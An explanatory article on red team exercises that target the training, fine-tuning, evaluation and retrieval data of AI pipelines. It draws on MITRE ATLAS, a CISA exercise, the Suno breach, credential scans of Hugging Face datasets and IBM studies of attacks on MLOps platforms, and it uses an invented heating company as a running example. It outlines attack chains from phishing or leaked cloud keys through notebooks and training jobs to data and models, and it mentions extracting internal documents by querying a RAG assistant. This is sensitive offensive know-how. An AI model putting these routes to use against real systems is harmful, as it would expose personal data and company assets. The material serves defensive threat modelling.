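# Training and Fine-Tuning Data as a Target in Red Team Exercises on AI Pipelines

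## What red teams look for after a break-in, and the data an AI pipeline holds

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, in order to find weaknesses. The organisation and the team agree in advance on an objective, which is the asset or outcome the team will try to reach. Source code and customer records are common objectives. Organisations that train or adapt AI models also hold the data they use to train and test those models. This data is now a suitable objective too, because it is expensive to assemble and often contains customer records.

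Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the army's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had teams assess the security of classified systems.

### From foothold to objective

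A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes it as an assessment of systems or single components to find vulnerabilities within set limits of time, resources and skill. A red team exercise also examines how well the organisation can defend itself, according to NIST text reproduced by ATO Pathways, and the team may target people as well as machines, by email, by telephone or by looking over someone's shoulder. In NIST's glossary entry for *red team exercise*, the simulated adversary tries to compromise missions and business processes. NIST's *red team* entry adds that the team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders.

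A penetration tester who finds a hole in a website reports it, while a red team uses it to break in and keeps going. The exercise also tests whether anybody notices.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran one such exercise over about three months against a critical infrastructure organisation, at the organisation's request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes it in unusual detail. The team first sent tailored emails to 13 people. One recipient ran the team's payload, but a technical control that the team had not known about blocked it. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and gained a foothold through a back door on a web server, which an earlier security assessment had apparently left behind.

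The team used the web server to reach a shared file store with the home directories (personal folders) of hundreds of Linux users. The organisation had switched off a default protection there to suit some old systems, so anyone with full control of one connected machine could read everybody's files. The team searched those folders and found 61 private keys and a file with a working username and password in plain text. The keys opened two accounts with full control over hundreds of servers. About two weeks after getting in, the team also controlled a server that manages logins for the whole Windows network.

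Post-exploitation is everything a red team does after gaining a foothold, although CISA uses the term only for the last stage, in which its team pursued its objectives. The organisation's trusted agents, the insiders who coordinate an exercise with the team, supplied the network ranges that held sensitive business systems and then a list of priorities. The team gained access to administrators' workstations but never found a way into the network that held the industrial devices. Its easiest route to sensitive systems was a management server, which configures many other machines and held a key to six of them in six separate network ranges. Defenders detected this access because the team used the key at unusual hours and for unusual lengths of time.

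AI teams have weak points similar to both of these. Their engineers keep working copies of data in home directories on shared servers, and their scheduling and training systems hold credentials for many data stores.

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, which most security teams use to describe an intrusion. It groups behaviour by purpose, with each purpose called a "tactic" and each way of achieving it a "technique". The current release, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics for company networks. Reconnaissance and resource development come before the break-in, and initial access is the break-in. The other twelve mostly describe what attackers do once inside. Eight of them are running code, keeping access, gaining permissions, hiding, disabling security tools, stealing credentials, controlling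 compromised machines from outside, and doing damage. The four that matter most for data are discovery (working out what the environment contains), lateral movement (going from one system to another), collection (gathering the data of interest) and exfiltration (getting that data out).

Real intruders do not follow the list in order. CISA's team went back to reconnaissance when its emails failed, and it searched for credentials again when it moved from the Linux machines to the Windows ones.

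### The other meaning of "AI red teaming"

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "AI red teaming" has mostly meant typing prompts into a model to find out whether it will produce wrong or harmful answers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers red teaming in cybersecurity relatively mature and well understood, and the AI version fuzzier. Much AI red teaming is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attack model writes probing inputs, a target model receives them, and a judge model assesses the outcome.

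 In the setup that the review describes, a human tester sets the objective and the attack model works towards it.

A red team whose objective is a dataset can meet it without prompting the model, while a tester who works through prompts doesn't need to know where the company keeps its training data.

Several researchers think AI red teaming has become too narrowly focused on prompting. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams put little effort into threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. Doing this changes the exercise a good deal, because a rival who wants a company's data will probably attack the storage account rather than the chat window. Majumdar and colleagues propose that teams examine the whole life of an AI system in seven stages, from inception to retirement. At the data stage, they want teams to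 look at how an organisation collects and stores data, who has access to it, and where each dataset came from. They also warn that data can survive in backups after a system is retired.

They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI systems, which behave probabilistically. That concern applies to a model's behaviour, but much less to a stored dataset, which an intruder either can or cannot read.

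### Where NVIDIA puts the data

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a red team that does both kinds of work, with security specialists and data scientists working together. NVIDIA's introduction to the team's methods, an early statement of this approach, defines a machine learning system broadly enough to include the processes and systems used to build the model. A "data lake" (a large store of raw data) that holds training data is therefore as much a part of the system as the web server that runs the finished model.

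NVIDIA then divides the lifecycle into eight phases: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. Two phases have "data" in their names, but evaluation also needs test data and monitoring can produce logs, so most of the lifecycle involves data. The phases depend closely on each other, so a compromise in one is likely to affect its neighbours. NVIDIA's remedy is "privilege tiering", which gives each phase its own permissions so that an account from one phase does not give access to the next.

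The framework also offers seven scenarios for a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident without attacking anything. In one, engineers have trained several models on a dataset that turns out to contain personal information, and a customer is now asking about it. In another, a storage bucket is open to the public and a stranger has changed files in it. None of the seven is only about someone copying the training data, though the open bucket scenario comes close. The eight phases also have no obvious place for a retrieval store, the searchable collection of documents that many assistants use to answer questions.

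### Marlpit Heating and its support assistant

Marlpit Heating, a company invented here to show how the data stores differ, sells boilers and internet-connected thermostats. Its support assistant answers simple questions on the website and drafts replies to harder ones for the staff.

The data begins as support tickets, in which customers give their names and addresses and attach photographs of leaking pipes. Some also include the code for the side gate or the dates of their holiday. Every night a service account (an identity that a program uses to reach other systems) copies the new tickets from the helpdesk system to a bucket (a storage area) in Marlpit's cloud account. A script then removes duplicates and spam and replaces names and phone numbers with placeholders. It works reasonably well on the form fields but misses a fair amount in the free text, including gate codes.

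The roughly 1.5 million cleaned tickets are a training corpus, the data from which a model is first trained. Marlpit uses them to train a small model that sorts incoming tickets by type of fault. The assistant is a language model that Marlpit downloaded and then adapted with a fine-tuning set, which is a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. This one contains 20,000 customer questions, each with a good answer. Marlpit's engineers picked the questions, and an outside labelling contractor rated and rewrote the answers.

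When a customer asks a question, the assistant first searches the retrieval store, which holds manuals, internal repair notes and a selection of solved tickets. Indexing software has split these documents into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that the assistant can find passages close in meaning to the question. Before each new version goes live, engineers test it on an evaluation set of 1,500 questions with reference answers and grading code. The live assistant logs every conversation, and every few months the engineers select new fine-tuning examples from those logs, which adds more customer data to the fine-tuning set.

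Each step also leaves copies of the data behind, and those copies are seldom readable by the same people as the original.

| Copy | How it comes about | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tickets | Customers write them into the helpdesk system | Support staff; the helpdesk supplier's administrators |
| Nightly export | A service account copies new tickets to a bucket | That service account; data engineers; cloud administrators |
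| Training corpus | The cleaning script writes it to a second bucket | Data engineers; every training job |
| Notebook caches | Engineers load some data to look at it, and a copy stays on disk | The engineer; anyone with administrator rights on the shared notebook server |
| Fine-tuning set | Engineers build it in the MLOps platform, the software that manages datasets, training runs and models | The whole machine learning team; the platform's administrators and service account |
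| Labelling upload | Marlpit sends questions and draft answers to the contractor | The contractor's labellers and managers |
| Hosted trial | An engineer once uploaded the fine-tuning set to an AI company's tuning service, to compare results | Anyone with a login to Marlpit's account there; some of the supplier's staff |
| Checkpoints | Training jobs save the half-trained model at intervals, with a snapshot of the data beside it | Anyone who can open the training project |
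| Retrieval store | An indexing job copies documents and computes embeddings | The assistant's service account; indirectly, anyone who can question the assistant |
| Evaluation set | Engineers keep it in the code repository with the grading code | Every developer at Marlpit |
| Conversation logs | The assistant records each question, the passages it found and its answer | Operators, the people who run the systems; a monitoring supplier |
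| Backups | A weekly job copies the buckets and servers | Infrastructure administrators; the backup service account |

Marlpit wrote its rules on customer data for the helpdesk system, so they cover only the first row of the table. If a customer asks Marlpit to delete a ticket, the support team deletes it from the helpdesk. Copies remain in the export, the corpus, the caches and the backups, and nobody has a list of where else to look.

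The notebook server probably deserves the most attention. Notebooks are documents where engineers run code and see the results beside it, and people treat them as scratch paper. NVIDIA warns that teams often start notebook servers with the login turned off. Even with a login, Marlpit's server resembles the shared home directories in the CISA exercise because it holds many people's working files, occasionally including the credentials they used to fetch the data.

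### How MITRE ATLAS describes the theft of AI data

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's public companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It changes fast. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases, and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project with industry that began in 2024. The definitions here come from the July version of the data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

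Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in that file are cross-referenced to a tactic in ATT&CK, and only "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging" are specific to AI. The broad steps of stealing a dataset are therefore much like those of stealing anything else, and ATLAS mostly adds detail about where the intruder looks.

In "Discover AI Artifacts", an intruder searches private sources to learn which AI materials exist on a system. MITRE's examples include the systems that manage training and testing data, software repositories and collections of models. At Marlpit, an intruder could do this simply by opening the MLOps platform with an engineer's account and reading the list of datasets. In "AI Artifact Collection", the intruder gathers the artifacts. These include models, datasets and telemetry from people's interactions with a model, so Marlpit's conversation logs count as well as its fine-tuning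 set.

ATLAS has two easily confused entries for getting data out. "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" is ordinary theft, in which the intruder copies files out of the network. MITRE describes it in one sentence and refers the reader to ATT&CK for more. In "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", the attacker, who needs no access to the files, queries the finished model and tries to use its responses to work out what was in the training data or to build a copy of the model.

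MITRE lists the resulting harm as "AI Intellectual Property Theft", under external harms. It notes that a company's own training data is expensive to gather and label, and that thieves may target it.

Each technique also has a maturity grade of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in rising order. Collection, ordinary exfiltration and intellectual property theft are graded Realized, and discovery is graded Demonstrated. The two methods for inferring training data from a model's responses are graded only Feasible. These grades are weaker evidence about datasets than they look, because the collection and theft entries also cover models, and one stolen model could be enough to justify a Realized grade.

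Red teaming by prompting and red teaming by break-in overlap in one place, the retrieval store. Answering with the help of such a store is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Under "RAG Databases", MITRE describes an adversary who prompts an AI service to fetch material from the store, which can include most of an organisation's internal documents. An intruder with a Marlpit support login could ask the assistant for the repair notes.

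D3FEND, a related catalogue of countermeasures, has less detail. Its page for MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* repeats the definition and includes a call for contributions, because nobody has yet linked the technique to the files and systems it affects.

ATLAS also had no tactic for moving from the foothold to the data until MITRE added "Lateral Movement" on 27 October 2025. The entry lists model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases (which store embeddings), notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may move to. It adds that AI agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. Marlpit has nearly everything on that list, and its notebook server can already read the export bucket, the training corpus and the MLOps platform.

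## Why a dataset can rank with source code and customer records

An intruder on Marlpit's notebook server could read most of the company's datasets, but might prefer the customer records in the helpdesk system or the thermostats' source code. Whether a dataset should be the objective of a red team exercise depends on how much damage an attacker could do with it, compared with those other targets.

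### Starting from the assets

Catalogues such as ATLAS begin with an attack, and a defender then works out whether it would succeed against a particular product. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes starting with the assets, meaning the valuable things that need protection. The defender lists them and notes what every known weakness would let an attacker do to each one. When somebody publishes a new attack, the defender checks its requirements against the list instead of analysing the whole product again.

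An asset can be valuable in itself or only because it protects or leads to something else. In the Intel example, an encryption key has no value of its own, but a thief needs it to read the encrypted personal data.

The method also distinguishes more kinds of read and write access than most security work does. An attacker may be able to read a whole dataset, read part of it, infer some of its properties from outside, or only see when a program uses it. The weakest form of write access, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call "contribute", is the ability to add material without seeing the rest. Anyone who opens a support ticket with Marlpit can do this, because the nightly export copies the ticket towards the training corpus.

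The dataset has been called the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system. In ordinary software, developers write the rules, while a model learns its rules from training data, so changing the data indirectly changes the rules. This is a good reason to protect data against tampering. It is a weaker reason to guard against theft, because copying a dataset leaves the model unchanged, and the harm then depends on what the data contains.

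### Four assets compared

| | Source code | Regulated personal data | Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to rebuild | Often years of engineers' work | The company would have to ask its customers again | The computing bill for training, and the staff to run it | Anything from a night's processing to years of paid labelling |
| Harm if read | Rivals learn how the product works; intruders look for flaws and passwords | Fraud against the people described; fines and lawsuits | Others can run the model without paying | Depends on the content: personal details, passwords, costly expert answers, evidence of copying |
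| Harm if altered | The product does what the intruder wants | Wrong bills and wrong decisions about people | The model misbehaves, perhaps only in rare cases | The next model learns from the changes |
| Usual size | Megabytes to gigabytes | Megabytes to terabytes | Gigabytes to terabytes | Megabytes to petabytes |
| Copies | A main repository and one on each developer's machine | A main database, exports and backups | A registry, the servers that run the model and backups | Often many, in places with different owners |
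| Can the owner undo a theft? | Partly, by changing passwords and fixing flaws | No | Hardly; the thief's copy goes on working | No |

The dataset column has the widest ranges, most clearly for cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, this would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. But this is a position paper about fair pay for writers, and almost no developer pays this price. A rival can download the same web pages. The estimate is a better guide to the cost of data that somebody did pay people to produce, such as Marlpit's fine-tuning set.

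Extra copies of a dataset make it easier to steal and harder to clean up. Suppliers hold some of these copies, and labelling contractors such as Mercor have had breaches.

The last row matters most after a theft. The owner of a leaked password can change it, making the stolen copy useless, but nobody can do this for a corpus. Even if Marlpit told 100,000 customers that their addresses and holiday dates had leaked, they would still live at those addresses.

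In practice, many owners don't change the password either. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, rechecked 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 88% still worked, and the median working key was five years old.

### What attackers want from AI data

*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* gives four motives for attacking the systems that hold AI data. Hawkins and Thompson, who wrote it, are members of X-Force Red, IBM's team of authorised attackers.

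One motive for theft is to save money, since a thief with somebody else's training data and model can avoid much of the cost of development. A rival boiler maker could get some use out of Marlpit's 20,000 good answers, but it would take a legal risk for a modest saving. The motive is much stronger when the target has spent years paying doctors or lawyers to write answers.

A dataset can also be worth stealing for the sensitive content in it. Training data and retrieval stores may contain personal or medical details, and the data behind a coding assistant may contain passwords. A thief can profit from these without knowing anything about AI.

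The third motive is extortion, where the attacker threatens to publish the data unless the owner pays. This can work even if the data is useless to the attacker, as long as publishing it would embarrass or harm the owner.

The remaining motive is disruption. An attacker who tampers with a model, for example by poisoning its training data, can make a service that depends on the model unreliable. The attacker has to alter the data to do this, whereas a copy is enough for the other three motives. A dataset that anyone can download may therefore still need protection against changes.

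Hawkins and Thompson also point out that stolen training data shows how a model learns, which can help attackers plan a later attack on it. They don't say how often each motive occurs, and there were probably few cases to count, since they date the first known real-world attack on an AI framework to 2024.

### Working passwords inside training data

Truffle Security has also measured how often datasets contain credentials that give access to other systems. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, published in June 2026 by the company's founder, Ayrey, describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The company copied 187 million files from about 815,000 datasets, 7.6 petabytes in all, searched them for credentials, and tried each candidate against the service that had issued it. It found 221,303 different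 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

That is fewer than one dataset in a hundred, although about 145,000 of the scans did not finish cleanly, so the true number may be higher. The credentials are concentrated in large collections of code and web pages. The Stack, a collection of public source code, and datasets derived from it contain 51,571 of them.

Many of the keys give access to very little data. Truffle Security found 8,594 working database logins, but judging by their names, most of the databases seem to be for tutorials and hobby projects, and the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 megabytes. Other keys were dangerous, including one that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population. Another 223 let their holder change code on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed,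 and 237 let their holder change models or datasets on Hugging Face itself.

In Intel's terms, a dataset can therefore be both valuable in itself and a stepping stone. Most of the keys, however, belonged to strangers. They had leaked on the web, and a program gathering training data picked them up. Every cloud or database key that Truffle Security could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. Of the Hugging Face keys it could trace, about 700 came from elsewhere and 63 were the publisher's own. A stranger's key would not get a red team any further into Marlpit, and Marlpit cannot authorise its use.

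The scan also shows how hard it is to remove a secret once it has been copied from one dataset to another. About 44% of the working credentials were in more than one dataset. One key that someone pasted into a ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 datasets after the conversation was included in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Marlpit's fine-tuning set similarly draws on its conversation logs, so a password that a customer types into the assistant could appear in the next version of the data.

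It is unclear how far the public figures apply to private data. Ayrey says he can't tell what is in the training data for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their makers keep it private. A corpus of boiler complaints probably holds far fewer cloud keys than a collection of source code. But people are often less careful with files they believe to be internal, and a key that an engineer leaves in an internal notebook is likely to open the company's own systems. The public figures therefore don't give even an upper or lower limit for private data, and Marlpit would have to scan its own data to find out what it holds.

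### What the Suno breach revealed

Suno makes a popular AI music generator. In November 2025 a hacker broke in, after infecting an employee with a worm that collects logins for GitHub and cloud services. 404 Media made the breach public on 15 July 2026 in *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*.

The hacker had given the news site source code from 2023 and 2024. Programmers' comments in the code named the datasets Suno had built and gave their lengths: 113,879 hours under one YouTube label and 152,162 under another, 62,117 from the stock music library Pond5, 12,287 from the streaming service Deezer, and several smaller ones. Together they total about 382,000 hours, or more than 43 years of continuous sound. A few lines of comments were enough to reveal where the recordings came from, and none of the published accounts mentions theft of the recordings themselves.

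These lines were awkward for Suno because record companies were already suing it for copyright infringement. Suno had told the court that it gathered its data while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* points out that Deezer and Pond5 charge for access. Suno replied that the incident "primarily involved outdated source code" and that it had always disclosed its use of publicly available music.

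The breach added less to the court case than it might have, because Suno had told the record companies in May 2025, six months before the break-in, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube and with which kinds of tools. In August 2026 a judge allowed Universal and Sony to add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that their complaint cites Suno's written answers as support. Suno formally admitted the downloading on 1 September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, but maintained that its copying was fair use. Jamendo, another music platform named in the stolen code, had sued two weeks before the article appeared.

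The hack made public a list of sources that the other side already partly knew. A list like this could prompt a lawsuit against a company that nobody is suing yet.

Losing the corpus itself to an opponent would have been far worse, and the lawsuit gives some idea of the scale. The record companies first sued over 560 recordings, then used audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound, to identify 61,026 more in Suno's training data. The judge refused to add them to the existing case, so the companies filed another over 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) records that Suno answered it in October. At the legal maximum of $150,000 for each work, the possible damages rise from $84 million to about $9 billion. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent and that a court could award as little as $200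 a work.

The law firm CMS reports that on 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled largely against Suno, finding that the company had used protected songs in training and must pay damages. The judgment is not yet final.

The same break-in exposed source code, the history of the training data and customer records. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026) entry lists more than 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of payment records with names and postal addresses. Two users have since sued over the exposure of customer data (Complete Music Update, 2026).

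Marlpit's cleaning script could be evidence against it, even though the company has no record companies to worry about. If an engineer once wrote a comment in the script saying that gate codes still get through, a regulator could use it to show that the company knew about the problem.

### Are datasets overrated as targets?

A sceptic could say that much training data is already public, that it is out of date by the time anyone steals it, and that it is too large to exfiltrate.

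A red team achieves nothing by taking a copy of The Stack, because anyone can download it. What an owner adds to public data may still be secret, including the choice of sources, the filters and the labels. Although Suno said the music it trained on was publicly available, the list of where it had found that music was damaging.

Age protects a dataset less than one might expect. The Stack v3 is a newer snapshot of public code from 224 million repositories, collected until August 2025. Nearly a year later, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found 543,699 credentials in it that still worked. The median one had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. An old dataset can therefore hold a great many working credentials, although Truffle Security doesn't count the ones that had stopped working, so the figures don't show that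 a typical old password still works. Personal details such as home addresses stay accurate even longer, because people seldom move. Old data does lose value for a rival who wants to match the current product.

Size makes only the largest datasets hard to steal. Copying 7.6 petabytes out of a company would be slow and conspicuous, but Marlpit's 1.5 million cleaned tickets, at two kilobytes of text each, come to about 3 gigabytes, and 20,000 questions with answers would fit in 40 to 100 megabytes. An intruder can also search a large corpus in place and copy only the passwords.

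The sceptic's objection therefore holds for raw text from the public web, which is what most people think of as "training data". It is much weaker for the smaller private datasets that an ordinary company builds from its own records.

### Scoring three of Marlpit's datasets

Marlpit's security manager scores three datasets from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The manager doesn't score them on size or on whether a theft could be undone, because all three are small enough to copy and none can be recalled once stolen.

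| Dataset | Cost to rebuild | Harm if read | Harm if altered | Route onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus (1.5 million cleaned tickets) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning set (20,000 questions and answers) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluation set (1,500 questions, answers and grading code) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Marlpit could rebuild the training corpus in a night by rerunning the cleaning script. The corpus scores 3 for harm if read because a gate code and a holiday date in the same ticket would tell a burglar how to get in and when the house is empty. Tampering would mostly send tickets to the wrong queue, which is usually a nuisance but could be dangerous if a ticket reports a smell of gas.

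The fine-tuning set was expensive because the labelling contractor's staff worked on every answer. Changing it could also do the most harm, because the assistant learns from it how to answer people whose boiler keeps cutting out.

Hardly anyone would want the evaluation set for its questions. But its grading code sends the assistant's answers to an outside AI company's model for marking, and an engineer has left the key to Marlpit's account with that company in the code. A colleague once uploaded the fine-tuning set to the same account.

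The separate columns help in choosing an objective, while the totals of 7, 9 and 8 do not. The training corpus ranks with the customer records on harm if read, because it largely consists of them. The fine-tuning set is closer to source code, because it is expensive to produce and dangerous to change. The evaluation set would not be an objective in itself at Marlpit, but every developer can read it, and a red team that wanted the fine-tuning set might well open the evaluation set first.

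## From a compromised account or server to the training data

Most published routes to training data resemble the one that starts with the key in Marlpit's grading code. An intruder takes over the login of a person or program, and it also gives access to a data store that nobody was thinking about when they issued the login.

### Why engineers can read so much

In *Becoming the trainer*, a 2025 study of attacks on the systems that train models, Hawkins advises companies to protect the people who use those systems as carefully as they protect database administrators. These users often have nearly as much access as the administrators, even though their work is mostly statistics.

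Exploratory work is one reason data scientists get broad access. They often can't say in advance which data will be useful, unlike a payroll clerk, who needs the same few screens every month. To find out why noise complaints go up in October, a Marlpit engineer has to look through many tickets about other things. Requesting each table separately would take longer than the analysis, so managers tend to approve access to the whole bucket.

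Shared storage adds to this, as it did in the CISA exercise. Training jobs run on whichever machine is free, so they all connect to the same drive.

The credentials also tend to last a long time, because a training run can take days and would stop if its credential expired partway through. Hawkins and Thompson point out that BigML, a commercial MLOps platform, issues API keys (passwords for programs) with no expiry date.

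Engineers can also reach the data through the MLOps platform, and this access is harder to see. When an engineer opens a dataset, the platform fetches it from the bucket with its own service account. The bucket's permission list therefore shows only the platform as a reader, even though anyone with a platform login can read the data. Operators can usually read even more, because whoever controls a machine can read the files and credentials on it.

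### Three commercial platforms

In January 2025 Hawkins and Thompson showed, with one example each, what an attacker with someone else's valid credentials could do on three MLOps platforms: Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML), BigML, and Google's Vertex AI.

In the Azure ML example, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a sign-in for the attacker's own device. This gives the attacker an access token, a temporary credential that the platform accepts in place of a password. The attacker can then do whatever the scientist can do in Azure ML, and copies the models stored there. A second login step, such as a code on a phone, would not reliably prevent this, because the scientist completes that step too. The company would have to block this type of sign-in for staff who don't need it.

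In the much shorter BigML example, somebody has left the organisation's API key in a public code repository. The attacker uses it to open the organisation's BigML account and copy private datasets. BigML also offers keys that cover only selected resources, which would have exposed less.

On Vertex AI the attacker starts further away, with malware on an ordinary employee's computer. The attacker gains administrator rights over the company's Windows network and uses them to get into a machine learning engineer's workstation. The workstation holds Google Cloud tokens, which give access to every model the engineer can reach. The weakness is that administrators of the whole network can get into a workstation that contains working cloud credentials.

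Only the BigML example ends with stolen datasets. The Azure ML and Vertex AI examples end with stolen models, but those platforms don't necessarily protect data better. According to Hawkins, the full white paper behind the study covers theft of training data on all three platforms.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, cites the study as evidence that the platforms are "vulnerable" to attackers with valid credentials. That is true, but the word could wrongly suggest a software flaw. In all three examples, the platform worked as designed and served a user who had logged in correctly. A software update would not fix that, so the company has to decide how much each login should be able to access.

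### Notebooks, code repositories and leaked cloud keys

*Becoming the trainer* describes seven scenarios from exercises that Hawkins and colleagues carried out for IBM's clients. Several involve MLflow, an open-source tool that tracks training runs and the models they produce, or SageMaker, Amazon's MLOps platform.

One attack chain begins with a phishing email to an employee. The team gains administrator rights on the Windows network and gets into a data scientist's workstation, where it finds the scientist's Azure ML credentials. In Azure ML it opens a notebook where somebody has written the username and password for MLflow in plain text. The team logs in to MLflow and copies a model. By then it has used four identities: the employee's, a Windows administrator's, the scientist's and the MLflow account's. If the notebook had fetched the password from a secrets manager (a program that stores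 credentials in encrypted form), the team could not have read it in the notebook's text, but it might still have got it by running the notebook as the scientist.

In another scenario, the team gains control of a training machine without logging in to the training platform. It finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change files in a project that trains a model. Many companies have automation that regularly fetches the latest training code and runs it. Here, the automation runs the altered code on a SageMaker machine, which gives the team control of that machine. Hawkins reports that such machines frequently hold credentials for MLflow or the company's data lake, and sometimes training data. The company apparently does not require a second person to approve code changes before they reach a training machine.

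In three more scenarios, the attacker starts with keys to an organisation's AWS account. In two of these, the attacker found the keys in a public code repository. Hawkins gives the minimum permissions the keys need in each case.

| What the AWS key allows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Reading SageMaker and cloud storage | Copy trained models |
| Reading SageMaker; reading and writing cloud storage | Replace a model with one that runs the attacker's code when a machine loads it |
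| Full control of SageMaker | Take over a notebook machine, with its credentials, its training code and any data on it |

The weakest keys, those with read-only access, may be the most dangerous for datasets because companies often give them out freely, as they seem harmless. Amazon's standard read-only permission for storage covers every bucket in the account, so a key with this permission can normally copy the training data as well as the models, unless the owner has restricted a bucket separately.

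None of the seven scenarios ends with the team taking a dataset. In two, the team reaches machines that may hold one, and the other five are about copying or altering models. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can get into training systems than that they can take the data.

Both studies also come from people who sell this kind of exercise, so Hawkins and Thompson have good reason to publish the chains that worked. Neither study gives the number of clients or attempts, or how often defenders stopped the team, so a reader can't tell whether such chains work at most companies or only at the worst defended ones.

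### Whoever controls a job can read its data

The repository scenario works because a training job must be able to read its training data. The job runs under a service account with that permission, and it runs whatever code it receives. Anyone who can change the code, start a new job or take over the machine can therefore read the data, even if they aren't on the data's own permission list.

The service account can also have far more access than the job needs. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a user allowed to run custom training jobs on Vertex AI could gain access to every data service in the same project. A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources, and a company may well keep its billing records and its experiments in the same one. Google has since fixed this flaw.

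Similar problems have come up since. In 2026 Unit 42 built an AI agent on Vertex AI and found that the service account Google manages for such agents had excessive permissions by default. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) describes a separate vulnerability that let users with few permissions take control of Google-managed accounts with access to a whole project. BeyondMachines' *Google Vertex AI Flaws Allow Low-Privileged Users to Hijack Service Agents* credits the discovery to the security company XM Cyber and adds that even users with the "Viewer" role, which companies give to people who are only supposed to view resources, could do this.

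According to BeyondMachines, Google responded that the services were working as intended. If so, customers can't expect an update to fix the problem and have to restrict the permissions themselves. They also have to know that a role called Viewer can, despite its name, lead to a much more powerful account.

### Datasets that run code

An attacker can also take control of a job through the data it processes, because some dataset formats can include a program that runs when somebody opens the data.

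*From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of open-source MLOps platforms by the security company JFrog, examined datasets that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face's widely used library for downloading and opening datasets would, by default, run a script that came with the dataset, so an engineer who only wanted to look at some data could end up running a stranger's program. Hugging Face changed the default in mid-2024, and users now have to allow such scripts explicitly. JFrog found no other library that behaved this way, and it considers the problem very rare for datasets compared with models, where most of the common formats can run code on loading.

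The danger remains, however. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, and the intruder then reached credentials and some internal datasets, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Marlpit's support tickets are mostly plain text, which does not run by itself. The risk is greater when an engineer downloads a public dataset to compare with Marlpit's own and opens it on the notebook server. A program hidden in that dataset would run with the server's permissions, which include reading the training corpus.

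### Servers that ask for no login

JFrog examined six popular open-source MLOps platforms and found that three of them, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, by default let anyone who could reach them over the network run code on them without logging in. The developers expected users to put the platform on a trusted network or add a login. JFrog doubts that many users do either, because people tend to assume that a platform has its own access control.

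JFrog expected more security flaws to emerge, partly because the platforms were young and partly because AI experts are seldom security experts. It counted 38 flaws rated high or critical in MLflow over two years, far more than in Jenkins, an older tool that does a similar job for ordinary software. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them, and researchers had only recently taken an interest in AI tools.

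The best-documented attacks involve Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over a group of machines, called a cluster. In March 2024 the security software vendor Oligo Security reported that Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page could run a program on it. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, regarded this as a feature because Ray is meant to run other people's code and Anyscale had told users in the documentation to keep clusters on a closed network. The official catalogue of software flaws listed the problem as "disputed". Many security scanners ignore disputed entries, so companies could scan their systems and get no warning.

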